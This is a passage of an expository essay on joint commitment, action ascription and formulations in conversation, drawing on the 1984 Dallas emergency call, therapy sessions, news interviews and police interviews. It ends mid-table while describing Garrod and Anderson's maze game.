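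Gilbert accepts that people can be jointly committed under pressure, because she doesn't regard the resulting obligations as moral ones. It still seems wrong to say that a suspect who falls silent has let the detective down in the way a friend who walked off would. Clark's 2006 paper discusses a case that counts the other way, Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Clark treats this as a joint activity and uses it to show the risks of joint commitments. If he is right, a joint commitment can keep people doing something after they have stopped wanting to, though the experimenter's authority may explain the volunteers' behavior just as well.

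Conversation doesn't seem to need a shared purpose beyond getting each turn understood. Interlocking intentions of Bratman's kind are enough for that, provided they can be small and form as people talk, and Searle's basic we-intention isn't needed. But people also hold one another to what they have said, and intentions alone don't explain that. Carassa and Colombetti make this objection to Clark's 1996 definition of commitment to a joint purpose, which requires the parties to identify the purpose, to be able and willing to do their parts, and to mutually believe that these conditions hold. On that definition, someone who agrees to an appointment and then changes her mind has simply ended the commitment, though in real life she would ring to cancel and give a reason.

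### Albert's walk

Carassa and Colombetti use Gilbert's idea to distinguish two senses of "meaning." Albert says to Barbara, "I think I'm going for a walk," not intending to invite her. She answers, "Sorry Albert, I'm too busy." He says, "Pity. Well, I'll be back soon." Then Barbara changes her mind and says her work can wait if it's only a short walk.

Albert meant that he was going for a walk. As Grice held, what he meant depends only on his intention, so nothing Barbara says can change it. But he and Barbara have also formed what Carassa and Colombetti call a joint meaning, a joint commitment of speaker and hearer to the fact that the speaker has performed a particular communicative act, in this case an invitation. Albert accepted Barbara's reading when he said "Pity." If he now says that he wanted to go by himself, he violates that commitment, even though he is telling the truth.

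Carassa and Colombetti think commitment also explains why Grice needed speakers to be so open about their intentions. Suppose Bob promises Ann to look after her garden while she is away. He has to intend that she recognise his intention to do it. He also has to intend that she recognise this second intention, since otherwise he would be hiding from her that he was committing himself, and the same argument applies at each further step. Carassa and Colombetti replace the endless series with one intention that refers to itself. Bob intends it to be common belief between them that he intends to look after the garden and that he has this very intention. Ann must then accept with an equally open intention of her own.

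In another of their examples, Ann comes out carrying a baseball bat when Bob's dog gets into her garden, and makes sure that Bob sees her. He recognises what she seems to intend, but she can put the bat down and nobody can accuse her of going back on anything.

For Carassa and Colombetti, a hearer's uptake is more than understanding the speaker but less than accepting what he proposes. When George says, "The director is a nut," Mary takes this up even if she replies, "I don't agree," because she treats him as having said it. If she says, "I didn't hear you," when she plainly did, she refuses to take it up. A ticketed driver may ask the officer whether there is some way to "take care of the ticket here". Both know he is offering a bribe, but if the officer shows no interest, the driver doesn't have to enter into a joint meaning that he offered one. Joint meaning is therefore more than common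 ground, since people can know something together without being answerable for it.

Bart Geurts develops the idea of commitment further in *Communication as Commitment Sharing* (2019). He treats a commitment as a relation between two people and a proposition. If I have committed to you that the shop is open, you are entitled to expect me to act accordingly, whatever I privately believe. People speak to share commitments, which let them coordinate their actions, and Geurts also explains common ground in terms of commitments. Buchanan and Schiller argue that speakers are sometimes responsible for more than the literal meaning of what they assert and sometimes for less, basing this on a general notion of responsibility for one's actions.

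On either account, a speaker who privately meant something else can still be committed. In Carassa and Colombetti's other main example, Barry asks his employee Evelyn whether she is free that evening, hoping to take her to dinner. She says yes and suggests they work on the draft of a project. "Oh, well ... yeah," says Barry, and they arrange to meet at the office at half past eight. Evelyn may have misunderstood him, or she may have known what he wanted. Either way, his question now counts between them as leading up to an evening's work, and he is committed to turning up.

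Albert's case is less clear, because "Pity" might only mean that he was sorry she was so busy. Even if it did commit him, he and Barbara can undo the commitment together. If she notices his face and asks, "Did you want to go on your own?", and he says yes, she will probably conclude that he never invited her. Lehroff and the manager's son likewise undid theirs when they found that the wrong Phil had answered.

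### Who decides what is meant

These theories support different claims about replies. Searle's we-intention is in one person's head and has no bearing on replies. In Bratman's account, people coordinate their plans, and a reply gives each of them evidence of whether the other has understood, so his theory supports only the evidence claim. Gilbert's theory, once Carassa and Colombetti apply it to talk, supports the settlement claim, since it explains why Albert and Barry have to act on readings they never intended. Geurts's theory supports the settlement claim too. Carassa and Colombetti reject the view that meaning is wholly a collective construction, and point out that joint meaning can conflict with what the speaker meant only if both are real.

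Clark comes closest to the constitution claim. Carassa and Colombetti quote a definition from his 1996 book, on which a speaker means something for a hearer only if the hearer recognises it as part of their communicative act. They find it unclear whether the hearer must actually recognise it or the speaker need only intend that she does. If actual recognition is required, Ruth didn't mean for Colin to shut the window, because he never realised that she wanted this. But the definition still wouldn't make opening the window what she meant. Similarly, Stone couldn't have told Clark that she was coming unless he listened, but she decided to come. The hearer would help determine whether the speaker has meant something, but not what she meant.

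The content itself would be joint only if a conversation were more like another of Clark's duets. He imagines a friend writing two piano parts so that neither he nor Michael can tell what piece they form until they play them together and discover "Greensleeves". Ann and Burton did something like this when he asked whether a peg was big enough. She said she guessed so, because there was no other side for it to come out of, and he said "M-hm." Clark calls the view they reached a joint position that belongs to neither of them alone. But that view is about the peg, and her answer did not change what Burton had meant by his question.

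## An emergency call that failed: how others decide what a turn is doing

Ann could see why Burton asked whether the peg was big enough, but a man who rang the emergency number in Dallas in 1984 could not see why the people who answered kept asking him questions. His mother was struggling to breathe and he wanted an ambulance. He and the call-takers quarrelled for several minutes, and help came too late. *When words fail* (Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen, 1988) analyses this one conversation to explain how the ordinary practices of talk alone could lead to such a failure.

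### The call

The man asked for an ambulance, gave his address and said "please", much as he might have ordered a taxi. The call-taker asked what the problem was. He said he didn't know, and that if he knew he wouldn't be calling.

In an emergency call, the caller normally says what has happened or what he wants, the call-taker asks a series of questions, and then she promises or refuses help. "What's the problem?" is one of those questions, and "My mother can't breathe" would have answered it. The caller seems to have heard a request for a diagnosis, which he didn't have. The call-taker had asked her routine question and got a reply that sounded rude and gave her no information.

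The call-taker established that the patient was the caller's mother and said she would put him through to a nurse, and he swore. According to The Hereford Brand (1984), a Texas newspaper, several nurses screened emergency calls. For the fire department, the transfer was the next step in handling his request, but for him it meant explaining himself again to somebody else with no ambulance on the way.

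The nurse asked whether he was calling from a house or an apartment, and he said, "It... it is a home." Park (2019) explains in *The simple words that save lives*, a BBC article, that the crew needs the answer to choose a stretcher, since only the light ones will go up several flights of stairs. The caller had no way of knowing why she was asking. When the nurse asked about the problem, he again said he didn't know. He said that his mother was having difficulty breathing only after the nurse told him to answer her questions.

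Next the nurse asked to speak to his mother. Whether a patient can talk roughly indicates how well she is breathing, so the nurse may have been trying to examine her by telephone. The caller had just described the trouble and apparently thought the nurse was checking his story. He said that his mother couldn't come to the phone and seemed incoherent. When the nurse asked why she was incoherent, he said, "How the hell do I know?" The nurse told him not to curse. He said he didn't care, complained about her "stupid-ass questions", and told her to just send an ambulance.

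The nurse said they only came out for life-threatening emergencies, and the caller said this was one. She passed him to her supervisor, who told him to answer the nurse's questions and threatened to hang up if he swore again. When the nurse came back on the line, she again asked to speak to his mother.

By then the fire department had an address and knew that a woman was having difficulty breathing and was incoherent. Park quotes the fire surgeon of Salt Lake City, who thought the caller had given enough information for the department to send an ambulance, a fire engine and paramedics. So the nurse had enough to act on. Whalen and colleagues conclude that what words count as, and what follows from them, depends on where in a sequence people say them and how others then treat them. Early in the call, "this is a life-threatening emergency" might have served as a report. But the caller said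 it right after the nurse stated the rule, and in the nurse's own terms, so it sounded like a reply in an argument.

Neither of them made the kind of correction Portia made when she told Agnes, "I'm not asking you to come down." The nurse would have had to notice that he thought she was doubting him before she could say, "I'm not doubting you, I need to know what to send." She seems to have thought him abusive, and he seems to have thought her obstructive, much as in the radio quarrel over the two wars. Park reports that call-takers now normally tell a caller as soon as an ambulance has left, and then go on asking questions. The questions can stay the same, because a caller who knows that help is coming can hardly take them for a test he has to pass first.

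### Other calls

Tanya Stivers, a sociologist whom Park interviewed, says that callers sometimes act as if the questions were "gate keeping" and think they must answer in a certain way to get what they want. They are partly right, since the nurse in Dallas was deciding whether to send anyone. *When questioning turns to face threat*, based on recordings, interviews and observation at one American emergency centre, similarly reports that the centre's training materials treated questions as simply a way to gather information, although a question can also threaten a caller's self-respect.

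*Misplaced Mistrust* examines a call about a genuine emergency in which the call-taker came to doubt a truthful caller. It traces the doubt to the exchange between them, in which the caller's attempts to back up his claims kept failing and each failure gave the call-taker more reason for suspicion. In *Something really weird has happened* (2015), a caller never managed to convey that her request was urgent, because both she and the call-taker kept returning to details such as who she was, where she was and her connection to the matter.

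Callers also upset the usual order by giving the reason for the call before the call-taker asks for it. O'Halloran, Whiteside and colleagues examined what happened when callers did this in Australian ambulance calls about patients in cardiac arrest. Hostility can also carry over from one call to the next. Svennevig (2012), in *On being heard in emergency calls*, traces how it developed across a series of calls that ended in a death.

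Researchers chose several of these calls because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often questions turn into quarrels. Park notes that the Dallas call isn't typical. In *From interview to confrontation*, Schegloff cites the Dallas study as a success because it traces a spectacular outcome to a slip in something mundane. But he warns that a dramatic recording can distract analysts from the technical question and draw them into taking sides. The better test of Whalen and colleagues' account is whether it would still explain the quarrel if the woman had recovered.

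### Austin on uptake

Clark's ladder of understanding builds on the work of the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. *How to Do Things with Words*, his lectures published in 1962, distinguishes three things a speaker can do. A person who says "The bull is loose" utters a sentence with a certain meaning. In saying it, he may warn somebody, which Austin calls an illocutionary act. By saying it, he may frighten the other person into running. This is a perlocutionary act, and it depends on how she reacts.

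Austin held that to perform an illocutionary act such as warning, a speaker must normally secure what Austin called uptake, which means that the hearer understands both what the speaker said and what he was doing in saying it. If she doesn't hear the remark, or takes it for country gossip, he has only tried to warn her. If she understands him but walks into the field he warned her about anyway, she has still been warned.

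Clark uses the same word for a later step, in which the hearer considers what the speaker proposes. Some acts need that step as well. If I say "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow", there is no bet until you accept it, even if you have understood me.

The Dallas caller's request secured what Austin calls uptake at once, since everyone he spoke to knew that he wanted an ambulance. It is harder to say whether the nurse's questions secured uptake. The caller understood them and knew they were questions, but he didn't understand what she was trying to do by asking them. Austin's theory doesn't explain in detail how a hearer works that out.

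### Form, place and role

The linguist Stephen Levinson gave such an account in *Action Formation and Ascription* (2013). Action ascription means treating a turn as a particular action, such as a request, a complaint or a question. Levinson defines it by what the next speaker's response reveals and, like Schegloff, treats the understanding as shared if nobody corrects the response.

The grammar and wording of a turn limit what it can count as, sometimes down to a single word. Park describes a study in which American doctors asked patients either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something" in place of "anything". Among patients who had a further concern, 90% raised it when asked with "something" and 53% when asked with "anything", which was no more than when the doctor didn't ask. The conversation analyst Elizabeth Stokoe suggests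 that people hear "anything else?" as a way of closing, as at the end of a meeting.

Hearers also use a turn's place in the conversation to decide what it is doing. At a family dinner that Schegloff analysed, a mother asked her son Russ, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ took this as the lead-in to an announcement, as questions beginning "Do you know" often are, and said, "Who?" When she replied, "I don't know," he understood that she had no news to give. He then took the same question as a request for information and told her who would probably be going.

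Hearers also judge what a turn is doing by who the speakers are and what each can be expected to know. A neighbour who asks "What's the problem?" may be offering help, while a call-taker who asks it is opening an enquiry. A statement can work as a question when it concerns something the hearer knows better, as when one colleague says to another, "You're away on Friday."

People must often decide what a turn is doing before it is over. The gap between turns is typically about a fifth of a second, and Levinson points out that planning even a single word takes around three times as long. In a recording reproduced in a note to *Contingency and action* (Curl and Drew, 2008), one woman proposes that she and a friend exchange packages. The friend says she has the first woman's book, "but if you don't mind I'd like to keep it awhile." The first woman comes in with "Oh please" just after "I'd", granting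 the request before hearing what it is, and tells her she's perfectly welcome.

Levinson also allows for larger courses of action, which he calls projects. A hearer may misjudge a speaker's project even when the single turn is clear. Loes saw that Marty wanted a calendar, but not that he wanted to keep it. The Dallas caller mistook the project behind a series of questions.

### "Could you" and "I wonder if"

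People can ask for the same thing in many ways, so requests are a good place to test how form, setting and role fit together. Curl and Drew compared telephone calls between relatives and friends with out-of-hours calls to doctors in Britain. Friends and relatives mostly used a modal verb, as in "Could you...?" or "Can you...?", while patients and their families most often said "I wonder if...". People calling service organisations from home also favoured this form.

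When Curl and Drew looked at more recordings, they found that this depended less on how formal the setting was than on what speakers knew or expected about the obstacles to getting what they asked for, which Curl and Drew call contingencies. A son who asks his mother to bring a letter when she visits knows that she is coming and that the letter is in the house. A woman ringing a doctor at night may not know whether doctors make visits at that hour, or whether her husband's stomach pains would justify one.

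The second dimension is entitlement, or how far the speaker presents herself as having a right to what she asks for. Drew places the forms of request on a scale, with imperatives and "I need you to..." at one end, displaying high entitlement and low contingency, "I wonder if" at the other, and "Could you" between them. Ruth's "Could you do something about that window?" was thus an ordinary way to ask somebody in the same room. Colin saw no obstacle to doing what she asked, but he misunderstood what that was.

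Callers to the doctor who described the problem as plainly serious didn't say "I wonder if". They worded their requests as if they expected help, as the account predicts. More surprisingly, the wording did not depend only on how ill the patient was. One caller reported an 83-year-old who had been unable to keep food or drink down for more than three days, and another an asthmatic child who still had trouble breathing after medication, but neither caller treated the problem as serious. No one who repeated a request used "I wonder if" the second time, perhaps because the caller had by then learned something about what was on offer or had run out of patience.

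Imperatives were rare on the telephone but not uncommon in videotapes of family dinners. Curl and Drew's explanation accounts for this better than politeness does, since nothing stops the person beside the salt from passing it. If people chose forms mainly to be polite, "Pass the salt" ought to sound rude among people who care about one another.

Their explanation risks being circular, because analysts can't see what a speaker thinks she is entitled to. If they infer it from her saying "I wonder if", they can't then use it to explain why she said "I wonder if". They avoid this problem only when the rest of the call gives separate evidence, such as the caller's description of the illness. The explanation also puts entitlement and doubt about whether the request can be granted on one scale, which hides cases where a speaker has both. A tenant whose heating has failed, for example, is fully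 entitled to have the landlord repair it tonight, but may well doubt that he can find a plumber.

The Dallas caller had a similar combination. He asked for an ambulance in a form that left no room for conditions, and he had good reason to think he was entitled to one. The fire department had a condition, but he learned of it from the nurse only after they had begun to quarrel. Many people presumably ask for ambulances in much the same words and get them, so the wording of his request can't have caused the quarrel by itself, but it helps explain why each new question struck him as an obstacle.

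### Whether the response decides

Some theorists conclude that a turn does whatever the response treats it as doing. They argue that the speaker's intention is private and that people build on the reading the response displays. If a remark gets an apology and nobody objects, it has worked as a complaint, and later turns will treat it as one. The Dallas call suggests that objecting doesn't always help the speaker. The caller protested that this was an emergency, but the nurse could send an ambulance and he could not, so her reading had consequences that his lacked. Friends can correct each other, but in calls like this one, "settled together" overstates the caller's say in what a turn means.

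*Action Ascription in Interaction* (2022), edited by the linguists Arnulf Deppermann and Michael Haugh, develops the idea that ascribing an action to someone is itself an action, for which people can be held accountable. A hearer who recognises a hint may treat it as idle talk because she doesn't want to do the favour. With "Don't curse me", the nurse openly ascribed an action to the caller and also rebuked him. The call was then about his manners as well as his mother's breathing.

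A hearer can also respond to a turn as a particular action without the speaker finding out. Stivers studied consultations between doctors and the parents of sick children. A parent who says "I'm worried it could be a sinus infection" may only want the child to have the best treatment. Doctors tend to take such a remark as a sign that the parent expects antibiotics, and become more likely to prescribe them. If the response decided what the turn did, this parent would have asked for antibiotics. She has no chance to deny it, because the prescription looks like a medical judgement rather than a granted request. The doctor's reading affects the child's treatment but doesn't settle anything between doctor and parent, because only the doctor knows about it.

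In *The Ontology of Action, in Interaction* (2014), and at greater length in *The Concept of Action* (2017), Jack Sidnell and N. J. Enfield reject the idea that hearers classify each turn as a type of action, such as a "request" or an "offer", before choosing a reply. Nobody has produced a complete list of these types, and many turns would fit several or none. A hearer can respond well to a turn's particular words, gestures and circumstances without first assigning it a type. People use the labels chiefly when they have to account for what somebody did, as when a person insists that she wasn't complaining.

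The Dallas call partly supports them. The caller himself called the nurse's turns questions, so both sides agreed on the labels, but they still quarrelled. A defender of action ascription can reply that "question" was too general and that the caller had given her turns a more specific label, such as "making difficulties". But if labels can be as specific as we like, it becomes hard to say how ascribing one differs from simply understanding the turn.

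In *Conversation Electrified* (2015), Rósa Gísladóttir, Dorothee Chwilla and Levinson recorded the brain activity of people listening to short dialogues in which the same sentence did different things. "I have a credit card" answers a question about how someone will pay, turns down a loan, or leads up to an offer, depending on the turn before. Brain responses to these uses began to differ about 200 milliseconds into the sentence, well before it ended, so listeners use the preceding turn very early. At first this seems to favour ascription, but the listeners had been asked to sort the sentences into kinds of action, which is just what Sidnell and Enfield deny that people ordinarily need to do.

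A refused request is still a request, which is a plainer objection to the claim that the response decides what a turn is doing. "We only come out on life-threatening emergencies" makes sense only as an answer to a request to come out. The nurse's response showed that she had recognised the request, and it determined the outcome. This is compatible with Austin's account, in which uptake requires the hearer to understand the request but not to comply with it.

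Cases where understanding fails too are harder. The philosopher P. F. Strawson suggested in 1964 that a speaker who warns someone must aim at uptake but need not get it. Rae Langton's *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993) sides with Austin that uptake is required, and concludes that if a man doesn't recognise a woman's "No" as a refusal of sex, he has prevented her from refusing, even though she used the right word and meant it. Daniel Jacobson objected that on this view she didn't refuse, so a man who went ahead would seem not to have acted against a refusal. Langton and Jennifer Hornsby answered that failing to refuse is not consenting, which meets the worry about consent. It still seems more natural to say that she refused and he didn't understand.

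Either way, the dispute is over whether the woman succeeded in refusing. Langton's argument depends on her having meant to refuse, since otherwise the man's failure to understand would have deprived her of nothing. Similarly, someone who says "I bet you sixpence" and gets no answer hasn't made a bet, but anyone who overheard could say what he was offering.

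## Interviews and therapy: restating the gist of what someone said

A woman who had been named "Slimmer of the Year" told an interviewer about her life before she lost weight. She spoke of a shell that protects you, though things sometimes creep through. She thought she had looked "a matronly fifty" at college. One weekend, when she was completely alone, she "almost jumped in the river" because she felt life had nothing to offer. The interviewer summed this up by saying, "You really were prepared to commit suicide because you were a big fatty." She said "Yes" and explained that she hadn't been able to see anything to look forward to.

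The slimmer heard how the interviewer had taken her story and could have objected, unlike the parents whose worries doctors silently took as requests for antibiotics. Conversation analysts call a turn like the interviewer's a formulation. In a formulation, a listener restates what someone has said, or draws a conclusion from it, and the speaker then confirms or rejects the result. John Heritage and D. R. Watson, who discussed the slimmer's interview in 1979, gave the word this sense. Garfinkel and Sacks had used it more broadly in 1970, for any remark in which people describe their own conversation. Their examples, quoted in Deppermann (2011), include explaining the conversation, translating it and remarking that somebody has departed from its rules.

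### Keeping, dropping and changing

A question like "You mean Monday?" checks one detail, but a formulation may cover several minutes of talk, so whoever makes it has to choose what to keep. Kurhila and Radice (2023) show in their encyclopedia entry *Formulation* that the interviewer preserved the moment when the slimmer thought of killing herself and deleted nearly everything else, including the weekend alone and the people who took her for older than she was. The interviewer also transformed what was left, saying "commit suicide" where she had said "almost jumped in the river", and "big fatty" where she had talked about a shell and looking fifty.

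The word "because" also came from the interviewer. The slimmer had described her looks and then her despair, without saying outright that one caused the other. She answered "Yes, because" and gave a broader reason, that she had nothing to look forward to. She may have been adjusting the interviewer's explanation while accepting the rest of the summary, or thought the two reasons were the same.

Heritage and Watson distinguished formulations of gist, which summarise what someone has said, from formulations of upshot, which draw out an implication. *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) reproduces one of Heritage and Watson's examples of an upshot. An interviewer asked whether the interviewee would take similar action if the occasion arose again. The interviewee replied that "we have never hesitated so far" to act where freedom was being abused. The interviewer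 said there might therefore be "another occasion on which you will use the law against unions", although the interviewee's answer had not mentioned unions.

In practice the two are often hard to tell apart. The slimmer's interviewer was summarising, but the "because" is an implication. Antaki and colleagues found that therapists used both types for much the same purposes, and that later researchers have largely stopped separating them.

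### Why "yes" is easier than "no"

A formulation and the reply to it make an adjacency pair, like a question and an answer. The person whose words were restated is expected to say whether the restatement is acceptable, so silence is noticeable. Conversation analysts say that the reply has a preference for confirmation. "Preference" here refers to how people usually build their replies, not to whether they personally want to agree.

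Roca-Cuberes, in *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions*, reports Heritage and Watson's explanation that a flat "no" suggests the other person wasn't listening or can't follow a conversation, so people who reject a formulation tend to combine the rejection with something they can accept. The interviewee in the trade-union exchange said "Not necessarily against unions", but against any body that had become over-mighty, and if that happened to be a union, "so be it". The interviewee thus accepted that unions might end up in court but denied that anyone was deliberately targeting them.

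Kurhila and Radice also mention formulations in which a therapist exaggerates what the client has said, apparently expecting disagreement rather than agreement.

Friends seldom restate each other's talk like this because, according to the conversation analyst Paul Drew, they don't usually have to reach an agreed version after long negotiation. People running meetings or interviews often have to. A negotiator in an industrial dispute, for example, may restate the other side's proposals in a way that helps his own side.

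### For the viewers

In September 2006, during a truce called by the armed Basque separatist group ETA, the journalist Iñaki Gabilondo interviewed Mariano Rajoy, then leader of Spain's opposition, on television. Gabilondo asked what would be happening with ETA if Rajoy were prime minister. Rajoy said at some length that his party's pact with the Socialists would be in full force. Under that pact, the two parties refused to negotiate politically with ETA and kept it out of elections until it gave up its weapons.

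Gabilondo said, "So there would not be an ETA truce now." After a full second, Rajoy replied, "Bah, we do not know that." Gabilondo suggested, more cautiously, that the truce seemed connected with the current process, and Rajoy said "No no no no" before Gabilondo had finished. Gabilondo then just asked whether the truce was worth it, and Rajoy agreed emphatically.

Roca-Cuberes, who analyses the interview, reports that Heritage found three uses of formulations in news interviews: prompting someone to say more, restating a position fairly, and probing what it implies. Gabilondo was probing. Viewers heard in one sentence what Rajoy's long answer seemed to commit him to, and Rajoy had to say whether it did. If the two had been alone, Gabilondo might not have needed to spell it out.

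German speakers use different words to introduce a conclusion they want the other person to confirm and one they are using against that person. *Inferential Practices in Social Interaction* (Deppermann 2018) draws on German recordings of everyday talk, young people's conversations, television and public meetings. On a talk show about life in the former East Germany, the host asked a guest from the East whether people there had been friends only because one had a boat and another a cottage. The guest said no, they had lived together as human beings. A guest from the West replied that he assumed, then, that the friendship still existed and the other guest would have nothing to complain about. He introduced both conclusions with *dann*, "then", and turned to somebody else without waiting for a full answer. Deppermann calls these inferences unilateral because the speaker is not claiming that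 the other person meant them.

A speaker who uses the German word *also* ("so") presents an inference as what the other person meant and expects confirmation. During a driving lesson, the instructor asked a student whether they could drive straight on. She said no, and he told her they could. She asked whether that was a street ahead, and he said yes, and that they had to get there. "*Also* a change of lane," she said. He confirmed it and added that she could have seen this earlier.

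### What people leave unsaid

Formulations are the inferences that speakers put into words. Deppermann argues that conversation analysts, who prefer to study what people visibly do, have neglected the much larger number that remain implicit. Some of these have a conventional marker. In one conversation among four friends cooking together, one described a trip to Bolivia, and another complained that she had never done anything that cool. The first friend told her to stop talking nonsense. When she admitted that she had done cool things too, the first friend replied "*Eben*", roughly "exactly, as I said". The word marks her admission as following from what the first friend had already said, but leaves her to work out how. Deppermann calls this indexing an inference.

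Most inferences have no marker. In one example, a couple preparing a meal had been talking about a home-baked pastry in the cupboard when the man said he was going to throw "it" away now. The woman asked why. "The garbage," he said, and she explained that she had thought he meant the pastry. Her inference came to light only because it was wrong. Deppermann concedes that when all goes well, an analyst can often show that a listener must have inferred something, but the listener's next turn gives no evidence of how she did it.

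At a public mediation session about a railway station in Stuttgart, a misunderstanding ended without the participants reaching the right inference. The chairman, Heiner Geißler, remarked that it was half past twelve, and somebody called out "the mainline", the next topic. Geißler said, "Shall we perhaps, Mr Kefer, Mrs Gönner," omitting the verb for what they should do. Kefer began to talk about the mainline. Geißler said, "I thought we wanted to have lunch now." Kefer and Gönner took this to mean that Geißler wanted his lunch, and Gönner offered to break at once. He replied that he wasn't very hungry yet, and they went on with the mainline.

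Geißler told the others in his correction what he had been suggesting, but they then read a personal wish into it, which he denied. Deppermann thinks that by this stage they were negotiating what to do next, each giving way to what they supposed the others wanted. A chairman who had formulated the proposal in full would have prevented the misunderstanding.

### In the therapist's words

Antaki and colleagues studied about nine hours of cognitive behaviour therapy in Britain's National Health Service and about as much humanistic therapy with a private practitioner. One client said he wanted more freedom. His therapist asked what for, and he said to go sailing, go walking and meet people, "simple stuff really". After some further talk, she told him that "what you're saying" was that he wanted to fill the day with things he loved doing once he got his life sorted out. Half a second later, he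 quietly said "yes".

The therapist had turned his list of outings into a plan for his emotional life, on the condition that he sort himself out first. She presented this as his view rather than her own opinion. Antaki and colleagues think this is what makes formulations useful in therapy, since a therapist can change clients' words while appearing to hand them back. They also found therapists doing this when collecting facts. One client said that he had fewer visions at his parents' house because there were more people to talk to and more to do. The therapist restated this as the visions happening most when he was on his own and had nothing to do. The client took 1.2 seconds to say "yeh".

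Antaki and colleagues suggest that the pause may show reluctance. This is weak evidence, because the client had also paused for 1.2 seconds before answering the previous question, when he had plenty to say. A minimal "yeh" leaves open whether he agreed, half agreed or had stopped trying to explain.

A "yes" is easier to interpret in a psychiatrist's interview with a woman at a large Spanish hospital. The woman described the shop she had owned in Barcelona, which sold jewellery, watches and gifts from all over the world, and called herself an artist whose art was selling. The psychiatrist said, "So you worked as a shop assistant, basically," and the woman said, "Yes, yes." The psychiatrist added that the woman's husband, whom she had called a jeweller, had worked as a designer. "Yes, but there's more to come," the woman said, laughing, and went back to her talent for selling.

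Roca-Cuberes argues that the psychiatrist, by lowering the woman's occupation and raising her husband's, had begun to turn her marital troubles into a case of subordination. Two job titles are weak evidence for this. But the woman, who owned a shop, did confirm that she was a shop assistant, apparently to get on with her story, since people often say "yes" to mean "go on".

### On the record

Restating what someone has said is often harmless, as when a waiter reads back an order or an AI assistant restates a request before acting on it. The restatement matters more when someone is going to write it down. One client in the British therapy recordings gave a complicated account of her tablets, about which a nurse and her family doctor had given her conflicting advice. The therapist asked whether they should just call the problem "sleep" and, when the client said yes, whether to write it down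 as problem number two. This suited a form of therapy that begins by listing problems, but it left the conflicting advice off the list.

In a police interview, the restated version can become evidence. Diepeveen's *The suspect's statement in interaction* (2024) analysed recordings of 73 interviews with suspects in Norway. Officers regularly restated the gist of what a suspect said, keeping what was relevant and turning a layperson's story into a legally adequate one. Ferraz de Almeida and Drew, in *The fabric of law-in-action*, describe the same practice at a police station in England, where the suspects faced fairly minor accusations.

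Some of the Norwegian suspects confirmed the officer's version with a plain yes or by repeating it. Some rejected or challenged it. Others withheld their agreement, and officers then pressed them for an answer. Diepeveen sees both rejecting the officer's version and withholding agreement as ways suspects assert a right to "own" their story.

That right is hard to exercise once the interview is over. Diepeveen (2025), in *Who said what?*, compared recordings of such interviews with the police reports based on them. The reports leave out much of the exchange and tend to understate how far the officers shaped and rephrased the suspect's account, and readers often can't tell whose words they are reading. Komter writes in *The Suspect's Statement* that she began studying police interviews after watching trials in the 1990s. Judges read out sentences from police reports as the suspect's "own words",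 although they were obviously not how anyone would speak.

### Saying yes without agreeing

A suspect has more reasons to agree to a restatement than a politician on television. The officer decides when the interview ends and knows which details matter in law. A suspect who is tired or afraid of seeming difficult may accept a nearly correct version because correcting it would prolong the interview. The pressure can begin before anyone asks about the crime. Diepeveen, Svennevig and Urbanik, in *Suspects’ opportunities to claim their legal rights in police investigative interviews*, found that officers often word their questions about the rights to silence and legal help so that the expected answer is to give up those rights.

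Harsher methods make a "yes" even less reliable. Schell Leugers et al. (2026), writing on police interviewing in Europe, describe officers who interrupt denials, hint at leniency and present evidence that is sometimes fabricated. These tactics raise stress and encourage compliance, and researchers have shown that they increase the risk of false confessions. ScienceNordic's *Why do some people confess to crimes they haven't committed?* recounts a Norwegian case in which a man, after several weeks in isolation with investigators, confessed to a murder he could not remember. A court later acquitted him. Few interviews are that extreme, but the case shows that someone can accept a version of events that he neither remembers nor had tried to express.

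Less powerful people do reject formulations, however. A therapist was trying to find out whether a client on a psychiatric ward was there by court order. She asked if he was saying that he had ended up there "because you hit this person who had you at court". "No," he said, "that was a different guy." Antaki and colleagues think she failed because she was too tactful. She had avoided mentioning the order, and had said "hit" although he had told her that he kicked someone in the face, so he could treat her question as being about which man he had attacked. She had to ask him directly at the end of the session.

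He probably found it easier to say no because she had a fact wrong, and he knew the fact better than she did. The client who wanted to go sailing had no such fact to point to, so to disagree he would have had to argue about what his own wishes meant with someone trained to interpret them.

People can also fairly hold a speaker to what she has confirmed. If the slimmer had complained after publication that she never spoke of suicide, the interviewer could have answered that she had agreed to the word. She had heard it, had time to object, and had little to lose by objecting. Without those conditions, the confirmation binds her less, even if it still counts as binding on the record. On Gilbert's theory of joint commitment, people can commit themselves even under pressure, but that doesn't make it fair to rely on what they agreed to.

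Confirmed formulations strongly support the claim that replies settle what the parties may treat as meant, and they also raise a concern about who does the settling. They give weaker support than one might expect to the claim that replies are evidence of understanding. A formulation shows how the listener took the story, but the speaker's "yes" may show only a wish to move on. The parties may then use the confirmed version in place of the original, but the original keeps its own meaning. Antaki and colleagues could point out what a therapist had dropped because the client's earlier words were on the tape and made sense without her summary.

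One of their cases comes closer to the constitution claim, which holds that the exchange helps to make what was meant. A client had told his therapist that he argued with his father, felt stressed, went to his room to play on his PlayStation and felt a vision coming on. When she asked what sense he made of it, he said he didn't know why it happened. She reminded him of a theory linking hallucinations to stress, then asked, "Are you saying you think it was the argument with your dad?" He answered, "Yeah, I would think so."

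He had not said this a moment earlier, yet he and the therapist now both treated it as his view. He may well have formed it only as he answered. People say "I would think so" to give an opinion, and someone reporting what he had meant all along would more likely have said "Yes, that's what I'm saying." The therapist helped him form a belief about his visions, and he had meant it when he said he didn't know.

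## The maze game: matching words or checking understanding

When the therapist asked her client whether he was blaming the argument with his father, she proposed a view that he had to accept or reject. People also come to talk alike without anyone proposing anything. Some psychologists think this happens because partners keep checking that they understand each other, and others think partners mostly pick up each other's words. Much of this debate goes back to a computer game from the 1980s.

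Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, put two Glasgow students in separate rooms, each looking at a maze of small boxes joined by paths. Each had to move a marker, one box at a time, to a goal, and neither could see where the other was. Gates blocked some paths, and a player could not open his own. His screen marked certain boxes as switches, and when his partner stepped on one, all the player's open paths closed and all his closed paths opened. His partner could not see these switches, so a player who was stuck had to find out where his partner was and guide him to one. In some games a monster chased them both.

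The players therefore spent much of their time saying where they were. In 56 games, 29 pairs produced 1,396 descriptions, which Garrod and Anderson sorted into four schemes. The examples all describe the same box:

| Scheme | What the speaker does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Takes the listener on a route | "See the bottom right, go two along and two up." | 36.8% |
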